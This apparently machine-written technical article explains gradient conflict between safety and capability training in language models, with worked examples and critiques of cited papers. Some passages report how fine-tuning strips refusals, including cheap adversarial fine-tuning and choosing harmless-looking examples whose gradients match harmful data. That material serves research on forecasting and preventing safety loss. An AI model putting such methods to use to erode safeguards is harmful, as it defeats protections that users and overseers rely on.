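# Gradient conflict between safety training and capability training

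## Gradient conflict and the failures it is meant to forecast

Two training objectives of a neural network are in gradient conflict when a small change to the network's parameters that improves it on one objective makes it worse on the other. Researchers first studied gradient conflict in networks that learn several tasks, and later applied the idea to large language models, which developers train both to be capable and to refuse harmful requests. Safety training can make a model worse at following instructions, and later training on a harmless task can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Gradient conflict is a natural explanation for both failures. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute it before training starts, so it might serve as an early warning.

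### Losses, gradients and update steps

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training uses a loss, a single number that is low when the model does what the trainer wants on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each update moves the parameters $\theta$ a small step in the opposite direction, to $\theta - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. Fine-tuning, further training of an already trained model, repeats this update hundreds or thousands of times with a new gradient each time.

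Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good answers and raises the probability the model gives them. Preference training uses pairs of answers that somebody has ranked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the rankings and then train the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) computes a loss directly from the rankings, without a separate reward model.

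Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the effective weight becomes $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where the rank $r$ is small and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 parameters, while full fine-tuning trains nearly 17 million. Because the two methods train different parameters, the cosine between safety and capability gradients can differ depending on whether it is computed over LoRA's matrices or the full weights.

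### What one small step does to the other loss

The safety gradient, $g_s$, is the gradient of a loss that rewards safe behaviour, usually the refusal of harmful requests. The task gradient, $g_t$, is the gradient of a loss on a capability or a user's task, such as mathematics or classification. The two conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

$$\cos(g_t, g_s) = \frac{g_t \cdot g_s}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_s\|} < 0.$$

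The inner product in the numerator multiplies the gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the two lengths gives a number between −1 (opposite directions) and 1 (the same direction), with 0 for perpendicular. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, gave this definition for networks that learn several tasks at once, and Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, applied it to safety and user-task gradients in language models. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, had already used the sign of the inner product between two training examples' gradients to distinguish transfer (positive) from interference (negative).

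The reason the sign matters is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight slope over a short distance. Take a step of size $\eta$ down the task loss, and the safety loss becomes

$$L_s(\theta - \eta g_t) = L_s(\theta) - \eta\,(g_t \cdot g_s) + O(\eta^2).$$

So the safety loss changes by minus $\eta$ times the inner product, plus a remainder that shrinks with the square of the step. If the inner product is negative, the two minus signs cancel and the safety loss goes up. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, use the same formula for the damage that a new task does to an old one.

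Suppose a model has two parameters, with a task gradient of (3, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 2). Their inner product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. Their lengths are √10 and √5, so the cosine is −1/√50, or about −0.14. A gradient step on the task loss with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers that loss by about 0.1 × 10 = 1 and raises the safety loss by about 0.1. A step on the safety loss with the same learning rate lowers that loss by about 0.5 and raises the task loss by about 0.1. The two increases are equal because the inner product is symmetric, but the increase is 10% of the reduction for the task step and 20% for the safety step.

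The cosine also leaves out the gradients' lengths, which the formula includes. If the safety gradient were ten times longer, (−10, 20), the cosine would stay at −0.14, but the damage from the same task step would grow to about 1. Two fine-tuning runs with equal cosines can therefore do very different amounts of harm, even in the first-order approximation.

Training on both losses together can also lower both, even when their gradients conflict. Scalarization trains on a fixed weighted sum of the losses, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients. With equal weights, the sum in this example is (2, 3), whose inner product is 9 with the task gradient and 4 with the safety gradient. Both are positive, so one small step lowers both losses. Yu and colleagues also hold that conflicting gradients are not detrimental on their own.

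Cosines are tiny in real models, which have billions of parameters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.006 between full-parameter gradients and the direction from an aligned model back to its pretrained state, even where the relation was statistically significant. Two random directions in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so 0.006 is around two hundred times what would be expected by chance. A small cosine is therefore poor evidence that two objectives are unrelated, and a reader needs to know the dimension to interpret the value.

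### Taking the conflict out

If one component of the task gradient does the damage, the obvious remedy is to subtract it. Gradient projection does this:

$$g_t' = g_t - \frac{g_t \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s.$$

In the example, the inner product is −1 and the squared length of the safety gradient is 5, so the projected gradient is (3, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4). Its inner product with the safety gradient is −2.8 + 2.8 = 0, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order.

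Projection removes a share of the task gradient's squared length equal to the squared cosine, here 0.2 out of 10, or 2%. Progress on the task shrinks by the same share, from about 1 per step to 0.98, so projection barely slows the task for one step in one direction. When the cosine is small, projecting against a single safety gradient also changes the task gradient very little. At a cosine of −0.006, it would remove less than 0.005% of the squared length.

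Methods differ in which gradient they alter and when. Yi and colleagues project the user-task gradient only when the inner product is negative, and then add the safety gradient back as a separate term. PCGrad, the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, projects each conflicting task gradient against the others. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead alter the safety gradient to protect capability. They remove its component in a low-rank subspace, a small set of directions spanned by gradients on general-capability data. With (3, 1) as the only protected direction, the safety gradient (−1, 2) becomes (−0.7, 2.1), again losing 2% of its squared length.

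All of these guarantees are local. They hold only for the losses whose gradients were computed, at the current parameters, and for a step small enough that curvature does not matter.

### Capability lost, safety lost, and refusals that stop short

The alignment tax is the drop in general capability that safety or preference training causes. Sun and colleagues define it as the score on a general evaluation before safety training minus the score after. In their results, the tax varies with the evaluation. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 64.3 to 57.3 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and from 73.5 to 72.0 on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. Its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, was unchanged at 34.2, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's GPQA score rose. The tax therefore has to be forecast separately for each capability. Hu, Minixhofer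 and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, report that post-training damages not only accuracy but also calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

Some definitions of the tax claim too much. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" bring, which settles an empirical question by definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) more carefully treats the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, without presuming that loss is unavoidable. Gradient interference is also only one possible cause. Sun and colleagues list data curation, badly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and benchmark sensitivity among the others, and it is not obvious how a cosine could detect most of these.

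Safety forgetting is the loss of trained safe behaviour during later fine-tuning. It is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten adversarial examples, for less than $0.20. They found that ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened safety, though less. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code generation, German summarization and science questions in all six possible orders. After training on the tasks alone, both models had higher attack success rates than before, and much of the variation depended on which task came last. The standard precaution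 is to mix safety examples into the new data, but *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that this does not reliably preserve safety.

Forecasting the alignment tax and forecasting safety forgetting require different measurements, even though the inner product of two gradients is symmetric. Forecasting the tax means comparing gradients before safety training, on data for the capabilities at risk. Forecasting safety forgetting means comparing them at the already aligned model, on the user's data. The parameters have changed in between and the losses are different, so a strong conflict at the earlier stage is no evidence of a strong conflict at the later one.

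*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses "shallow alignment" for safety training that changes a model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, enough to produce a basic refusal. In one experiment, the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look safe on a standard test while its behaviour further into an answer has hardly changed. Unlike the other two failures, shallow alignment is not a loss, because it can occur without anything getting worse. Whole-answer gradients sum over all token positions, so the cosine between two of them does not show how far into an answer the training reaches. Measuring that with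 gradients requires splitting them by position.

### What would count as a forecast

The cosine between the safety and capability gradients shows whether they conflict. Testing whether removing the conflict helps requires training with and without the removal. To test whether conflict predicts the outcome of training, researchers would need to measure it before each of many runs and compare the scores with the results. Evidence on one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, removing conflict by projection might help on average even if nobody can predict which fine-tuning jobs will go wrong.

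A forecast here is a number measured before training that ranks outcomes better than simpler predictors do. The forecaster has to choose the test of the outcome in advance, because different tests can give opposite results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama-8B model fine-tuned on the mathematics set GSM8K. It gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on the benchmark SORRY-Bench, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent. A forecaster who picked the benchmark afterwards could claim that a conflict score had predicted either result.

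Ranking risk is a fairer test than predicting the size of the damage, because equal changes in parameters can produce unequal changes in behaviour. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked its drift along a direction they built by training a copy on harmful data. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast early drift, then to below 1 as the drift slowed. The ranking should also cover the whole range of risk. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier scores for identifying a dangerous subset of the training data without ranking the rest.

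A test of whether gradient conflict predicts safety failures needs at least a comparison with randomly selected examples, because a high attack success rate means little without one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts an experiment by He and colleagues, who selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients aligned with harmful data and pointed away from safe data. Fine-tuning on them raised the attack success rate above 70%, against 13% for 100 random examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the 100 least conflicting examples did less damage than fine-tuning on random ones, but still left attack success above 52%. In those experiments, conflict affected how much safety was lost, but safety could collapse even with little conflict.

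Gradient conflict should also be compared with predictors that are easy to compute, such as the length of the training answers and model size. Length matters because Wang and colleagues found that unnormalized gradient scores favour examples with short answers, whether or not those examples do more harm. For model size, *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which uses "safety tax" for a narrower measure based on refusals, found no significant rank correlation between that measure and parameter count across 17 models (0.17, p = 0.52). Stronger alternatives use the model's internal activations or differences in loss between models.

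Some candidates already satisfy the timing condition. In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) proposes a tax rate for each capability equal to the squared cosine between a safety direction and a capability direction, and suggests computing it before alignment training. These are directions in the model's internal representations, not parameter gradients, but the arithmetic is the same as in the projection example. A cosine of either −0.14 or +0.14 gives a rate of 2%. The rate measures the amount of overlap but not its sign, so it cannot by itself show whether safety training would harm or help a capability.

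Plausible geometric measures still need to be checked against measured safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a task gradient that starts perpendicular to safety-critical directions offers false reassurance, because curvature can bend the later training path into those directions. They call for predictive diagnostics. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado checked another plausible measure, how well fine-tuning preserves the direction in a model's activations that is associated with refusal. On Mistral, training on example refusals rotated that direction more than training to match the original model's outputs, so it looked more damaging by this measure. Yet it lowered attack success by an average of 51.1 points from the starting model, compared with 5.4 points for output matching.

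## What theory says an opposing gradient implies

A task gradient that opposes the safety gradient is certain to raise the safety loss only if the step is short enough. The next term of the Taylor expansion shows what "short enough" means. Write $H_s$ for the Hessian of the safety loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures curvature (how fast the slope itself changes). A step of size $\eta$ down the task loss changes the safety loss by

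$$-\eta\,(g_t \cdot g_s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_t^\top H_s\, g_t + O(\eta^3).$$

The second term does not involve the safety gradient. In the two-parameter example, projection turned the task gradient into (2.8, 1.4), which is perpendicular to the safety gradient. If the safety loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, a step of 0.1 along the projected gradient still raises the safety loss by 0.5 × 0.01 × 9.8 = 0.049, about half of the 0.1 increase that projection removed. With a curvature of 10, the rise would be 0.49, almost five times what projection removed.

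### Step size, curvature and Adam

Training steps are not always short in this sense. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges once the step size exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature, as *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how, at a fixed learning rate $\eta$, the largest curvature rises until it reaches $2/\eta$, after which the loss oscillates from step to step while falling over longer stretches. When the curvature equals $2/\eta$, the first- and second-order terms of the training loss cancel exactly along the sharpest direction. Fine-tuning a language model may stay further from the limit, but a small learning rate alone does not guarantee this, because the limit also depends on the curvature.

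Small steps also add up, and a long training run makes curvature matter more by shrinking the gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to pretrained models. The pretraining gradient is close to zero by the end of pretraining, so fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss by roughly half the squared distance the parameters travel, times the curvature in that direction. The paper tests this by reducing the curvature with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. When a 60-million-parameter model pretrained this way was fine-tuned on code, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally pretrained model that learned the code equally well. On the larger OLMo-2-1B, using the method for the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining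 cut forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. These experiments measured general ability and not refusals, but the same approximation applies to any loss near its minimum.

Curvature is awkward to measure, however, because it depends on how the network is parameterized. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that stretches a weight matrix along a few directions and inserts a layer that undoes the stretching. The network still computes the same function, but the largest curvature of its loss can grow without limit. Gradient cosines also depend on the parameterization. If the first parameter in the example is expressed in units a tenth as large, its entry in every gradient shrinks tenfold. The gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 2) become (0.3, 1) and (−0.1, 2), and their inner product changes from −1 to +1.97.

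Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, applies such a rescaling at every step. It averages recent gradients (momentum) and divides each entry by a running estimate of its typical size. Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *MAdam*, derive the resulting first-order change in each loss. For the safety loss it is

$$\Delta L_s \approx -\eta\, g_s^\top M^{-1}\hat{m},$$

where $\hat{m}$ is the averaged gradient and $M$ is a diagonal matrix of the typical sizes. The division by $M$ can flip the sign. Adam's first step shows this most simply. With no history to average, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, so that only the sign remains and (3, 1) becomes (1, 1). The inner product of (1, 1) with the safety gradient (−1, 2) is +1. The first Adam step therefore lowers the safety loss, although the cosine between the two gradients is −0.14.

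Both parts of Adam can also undo a projection. At the default setting, the averaged gradient is 90% history and only 10% the current, corrected gradient (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, 2026, *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*). *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) measured how often this happens in physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation and its boundary conditions at the same time. A projection method first built a direction that conflicted with none of the losses. Plain gradient descent then produced no conflicting updates. Under Adam, between 12.8% and 64.6% of updates conflicted with at least one loss, depending on the equation and the number of losses, and under gradient descent with momentum the range was 51.3% to 86.3%. Projecting the update after the optimizer had transformed it removed these conflicts and lowered the error in every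 setting. The percentages are unlikely to carry over to language models, but in any network a cosine between raw gradients describes a step that Adam does not take.

### When little safety gradient is left

A model that already refuses almost every request in its safety data has little left to learn from that data, so its safety gradient is small. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, safety training reduced the mean squared safety gradient along its strongest direction about a hundredfold in most layers. The cosine between the safety and capability gradients doesn't reflect this reduction, because it divides by the gradients' lengths. It can be large even when the safety gradient is too small to matter, and it is hard to estimate when the gradient is that small.

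Researchers estimate a gradient from a sample of examples, which adds noise. In many dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to both the safety gradient and the task gradient. If the noise is also ten times as long as the true safety gradient, it shrinks the measured cosine by a factor of about √101, so −0.14 appears as −0.014. Averaging over 100 times as many examples would reduce the noise to the length of the true gradient. Real noise can be worse, because the safety gradients of single examples lie mostly in a few directions. If the task gradient has a component in those directions, the measured cosine can be sizeable and of either sign, depending on which examples were sampled.

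*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) found this instability in small simulated circuits trained on two tasks in turn. The cosine between the tasks' gradients was steady when the tasks were identical or opposite. It varied more when they were partly compatible, in part because one task's gradient became small near a compromise solution. The paper concludes that gradient overlap is a local diagnostic and not a complete theory of forgetting.

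A negative cosine between two objectives' gradients needs to be compared with a baseline, because gradients from different batches of a single task can also conflict. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) compared multi-task with single-task training and found no evidence that conflict in gradient direction is specific to multi-task training. *Decoupling Endpoint and Semantic Transition Learning for Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval* (2026), a paper on image search, measures a baseline by splitting the gradients of a single objective into two groups and computing the cosine between the groups. Only disagreement beyond this level counts as interference between objectives.

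### The Alignment Instability Condition

The theory of Springer and colleagues starts from the extreme case, in which the safety gradient has vanished entirely. They define a model's utility for a safety skill as the average log-probability that it gives to ideal answers, and they assume that the aligned model already matches the ideal distribution exactly. Any change can then only lower utility. The loss of utility equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the original model's answers and the fine-tuned model's. At the original parameters $\theta^*$ both the divergence and its slope are zero, so the leading term for a parameter change $\Delta\theta$ is quadratic:

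$$\Delta u = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta + O(\|\Delta\theta\|^3).$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's output distribution shifts when its parameters move in each direction. The output distribution is more sensitive along directions with large eigenvalues. The cosine between the safety and task gradients is undefined in this setting because one of them has length zero. The outcome depends instead on whether fine-tuning moves the parameters along sensitive directions.

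A random update would barely affect safety. If $d$ of a model's $n$ parameter directions are safety-sensitive, a random step has about $d/n$ of its squared length in them, or one part in ten million for 100 directions out of a billion. Harmless fine-tuning damages safety far more than such a step would. Springer and colleagues conclude that real updates are not random and that the geometry changes as they accumulate.

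An update can also damage safety even if it is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which alignment moved the model. *AsFT* (2025) compares the parameter change produced by safety alignment with the change produced by fine-tuning on harmful data. The cosine between the two was about 0.0001, smaller than for random directions. The model stayed safe over a wide range of movement along the alignment direction but only a narrow range along the harmful one. The directions to which safety is sensitive need not be the ones along which alignment moved the model, which is a reason to define them by the Fisher matrix.

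The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts. In the formulas, $g$ is the task gradient at $\theta^*$, $H$ is the Hessian of the task loss, and $P$ is the projection onto the sensitive subspace.

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The top $d$ eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$. The eigenvectors of the top $d$ span the sensitive subspace.
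2. **Initial orthogonality.** The task gradient has almost no component in that subspace: $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The task gradient turns towards the subspace as training proceeds: $\|F^{1/2}PHg\| \ge \gamma$.

The vector $Hg$ in the third part is the rate at which the task gradient changes as the parameters move along that gradient. This rate of change can have a large component in the sensitive subspace even when the gradient itself has none.

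Springer and colleagues then follow gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the time $t$ corresponds to the number of steps times the learning rate. After time $t$ the parameters have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3).$$

Initial orthogonality makes the first term negligible inside the sensitive subspace, while curvature coupling keeps the second from vanishing. The sensitivity-weighted drift into the subspace is therefore at least $\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2$ minus a term proportional to $\varepsilon t$ and a remainder of order $t^3$. Because the safety loss is quadratic in the drift, it grows as $t^4$. If the task gradient overlapped the subspace from the start, the drift would be proportional to $t$ and the loss to $t^2$. Loss that grows as $t^4$ rises more slowly at first and faster later, which Springer and colleagues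 use to explain why safety seems to collapse suddenly.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero. The task gradient there is (1, 0). The safety loss is $50y^2$, so its curvature is 100 along $y$ and zero along $x$. The off-diagonal entry of the task Hessian is 0.5, so each unit of movement in $x$ changes the task loss's slope in $y$ by 0.5.

Descent on the task moves $x$ to $-t$ by time $t$. The task's slope in $y$ is then $-0.5t$, so descent also pushes $y$ upwards at a speed of $0.5t$. To second order, the drift along the safety axis is $0.25t^2$, which is 0.01 at $t = 0.2$ and 0.04 at $t = 0.4$. The safety loss is therefore 50 × 0.01² = 0.005 at $t = 0.2$ and 50 × 0.04² = 0.08 at $t = 0.4$. Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16, even though the task gradient had a cosine of zero with the safety axis at the start.

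Conflict does appear later in this example. At $t = 0.2$ the safety gradient has grown from zero to (0, 1) and the task gradient has turned to about (1, −0.1), so their cosine is about −0.10. Somebody who computed the cosine during training would see the damage while the loss was still 0.005, but nobody could have predicted it from a cosine computed beforehand.

### Whether the loss is inevitable

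Springer and colleagues call safety degradation under their condition "structurally inevitable". The claim depends first on whether real models satisfy the condition, and their experiments check only the first part of the condition. The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, estimated for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, fall off steeply. The experiments do not measure the coupling constant $\gamma$ or track the safety loss over training time, which would directly test whether the loss grows as the fourth power of time.

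The analysis also assumes that the model is already optimal for safety. If some safety gradient remains, the first-order term returns, and for small $t$ it outweighs anything of order $t^4$. This term can also have the opposite sign, in which case early fine-tuning improves safety. An appendix weakens the assumption to a quadratic lower bound on the safety loss around $\theta^*$. That bound still requires the safety gradient to be exactly zero, since otherwise a small step down the gradient would reduce the safety loss and violate the bound. In real models, the gradient is only approximately zero.

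The result is also local, and here the proof has a gap. Gradient flow moves the parameters a distance proportional to $t$, so the error term in the quadratic formula, of order $\|\Delta\theta\|^3$, is of order $t^3$. For small $t$ this error is larger than $t^4$, so the lower bound on the safety loss can be negative and so guarantee nothing.

A small change to the example shows that the gap matters. If the safety loss is $50(y - 0.25x^2)^2$ instead of $50y^2$, the curvature along the second axis at the starting point is still 100, and all three parts of the condition hold with the same constants. But the low-loss valley, which ran straight along the first axis, now bends in the same direction as the task's path, so at $t = 0.4$ the safety loss is about 0.00001 instead of 0.08.

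In the theory's terms, the sensitive subspace has turned during training. Springer and colleagues treat this case in another appendix, where the turning subtracts a term $\rho t^2$ from the bound on the drift. They describe such corrections in the main text as constant factors and lower-order terms, but $\rho t^2$ is of the same order as the drift itself. The fourth-power law therefore needs the coupling $\gamma$ to be large compared with the speed of turning $\rho$, and their experiments measure neither, so "inevitable" is too strong a word. The straight-valley example is still enough to prove that starting perpendicular to the sensitive directions does not guarantee safety.

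Projection changes the picture again. The drift theorem is about plain gradient flow, with nothing removed from the gradient. A method that removes the sensitive component from every gradient, even if it computes the sensitive subspace only once, never moves the parameters within that subspace, so the drift in the theorem cannot occur. The remaining danger is that the subspace turns and leaves the fixed projection guarding the wrong directions. The safety loss at $t = 0.4$ in the two versions of the example shows both effects:

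| Safety loss | No projection | Fixed projection, every step | Refreshed projection, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight valley, $50y^2$ | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Curved valley, $50(y - 0.25x^2)^2$ | about 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the curved valley, the fixed projection causes the damage because it stops the parameters from following the bend. A projection refreshed at every step keeps them on the valley floor in both cases. Springer and colleagues make an exception for projections that are continuously updated to track the sensitive subspace, so their abstract's claim that the drift is "invisible to all existing defenses" is broader than their theorem. Experiments are needed to determine whether refreshed projections work as well in a language model, where the subspace is estimated from a sample of examples and Adam rescales the projected gradient.

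### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested the quadratic formula by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Three datasets were harmless: dialogue summaries (SamSum), 100 random instructions from Alpaca, and 100 random problems from GSM8K. Three looked less dangerous than they were: risky financial advice, bad medical advice, and 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier method had selected for having gradients similar to those of harmful data. The seventh, Pure Bad, contained 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated each fine-tuned model's answers to 520 harmful prompts from 1 to 5 (most harmful).

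| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
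| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues interpret these ratings as confirming that degradation is unavoidable and varies only in degree. Two ratings do not fit that claim, because LLaMA scored 1.10 after LoRA training on either SamSum or GSM8K, no worse than its initial 1.11. GSM8K is also labeled harmless, yet it made Qwen almost as harmful as the bad advice did.

The Overlap Score puts the finished weight change into the Fisher quadratic form. For each weight matrix it takes the change $\Delta W$, flattens it into a vector, compresses it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection $R$, and computes

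$$\text{OS} = \big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^\top F\,\big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big),$$

with $F$ compressed in the same way. In full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had scores like those of Pure Bad, and the harmless datasets scored much lower. The exception was the selected Alpaca subset, which the score did not clearly separate from harmless data.

That exception matters because it is the case in which a warning would be most useful. Full fine-tuning on the selected subset took LLaMA to 3.70, against 1.76 for random Alpaca examples. A person reading the data would have had trouble telling those two sets apart, but could have recognized the bad medical advice without a Fisher matrix. The score also grows with the square of the weight change, so a dataset that simply moves the weights further will score higher. Springer and colleagues report no comparison with the size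 of the weight change alone, which would have shown how much the Fisher matrix adds.

Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness, even though the harmfulness ratings varied widely, from 1.10 to 4.89 on LLaMA alone. Springer and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weights, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less relevant, or its restricted updates may strengthen the curvature coupling.

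Even where the score works, it can be computed only after training, because its formula contains $\Delta W$. Springer and colleagues nonetheless describe it as requiring only the fine-tuning dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. Once training is over, a developer could test the model on the harmful prompts directly. A high score also doesn't specifically support the theory of drift, since a task gradient that overlapped the sensitive subspace from the first step would raise it too.

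A real forecast would replace $\Delta W$ with a prediction of it, such as $-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}Hg$. Springer and colleagues recommend estimating the coupling before training, but they think the necessary curvature calculation takes too much computation at present. That is certainly true of computing the whole Hessian, but the forecast needs only the vector $Hg$. This can be approximated from the difference between the task gradient at $\theta^*$ and the task gradient a short step away, which takes two gradient computations.

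## What multi-task experiments found about gradient conflict

Multi-task learning trains one network on several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a street photograph and estimating how far away they are. Researchers have for years altered conflicting gradients and compared the results with ordinary training, which gives direct evidence on whether removing conflict helps. A few of their experiments also bear on whether the amount of conflict predicts how well the network performs.

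### PCGrad and its three conditions

PCGrad, the algorithm that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds each update in four steps:

1. Compute a separate gradient for every task in the batch.
2. Copy one task's gradient and go through the other tasks in random order. Whenever the copy has a negative inner product with another task's original gradient, subtract the copy's component along that gradient.
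3. Do the same for every other task.
4. Add up the altered copies and pass the sum to the optimizer.

In the two-parameter example, PCGrad adds the projected gradients, (2.8, 1.4) and (−0.7, 2.1), to get an update direction of (2.1, 3.5), while the original gradients add up to (2, 3). The PCGrad direction is also a weighted sum of the original gradients, with a weight of 1.1 on the task gradient and 1.2 on the safety gradient. With two tasks, PCGrad always reweights the original gradients like this, and the shorter one gets the larger increase in weight.

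Yu and colleagues hypothesized that gradient conflict is harmful when it occurs with two other conditions, a combination they called the "tragic triad". The first is a large difference in gradient size, which lets one task dominate the sum. The second is high curvature, which makes a step help the dominant task less, and hurt the other task more, than expected from the gradients.

Shrinking the safety gradient to (−0.1, 0.2) shows the effect of length. The plain sum is then (2.9, 1.2), whose inner product with the safety gradient is −0.05, so a small step raises the safety loss. PCGrad gives safety a weight of 3 and the task a weight of 1.01, which makes the sum (2.73, 1.61) and the inner product +0.05. The cosine between the two original gradients is −0.14 in both versions of the example, but the plain sum harms safety only in the second.

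Yu and colleagues also proved that one PCGrad step reaches a combined loss at least as low as an ordinary step does, provided that the conflict, the curvature and the step size are all large enough. The step must be at least $2/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the lower bound on curvature along the combined gradient. This is the stability limit for a curvature of $\ell$, so the theorem covers only cases in which ordinary training is already overshooting. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may also help with smaller steps.

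PCGrad's experimental gains looked large. Yu and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 image dataset into 20 classification tasks, and adding PCGrad to an existing multi-task architecture raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, an agent trained with PCGrad solved all 10 tasks in the smaller benchmark and about 70% of the 50 tasks in the larger one, while an ordinary shared agent learned fewer than half of the tasks in each. Agents trained separately on each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller benchmark and 15 million more on the larger.

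### CAGrad

PCGrad has a weakness that its inventors acknowledged: it can stop wherever two tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if the combined loss could still fall. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, proposed CAGrad to avoid this. CAGrad starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for the update that does the most for whichever task gains least:

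$$\max_{d}\; \min_{i}\; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

Here $d$ is the update direction, $g_i$ is the gradient of task $i$, and the constant $c$ sets how far the update may stray from the average gradient. At $c = 0$ the method is ordinary gradient descent. As $c$ grows, it approaches the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), an older method that stops as soon as no direction improves every task. Solving for $d$ directly requires a search over every parameter of the network, but an equivalent problem has only one unknown weight per task.

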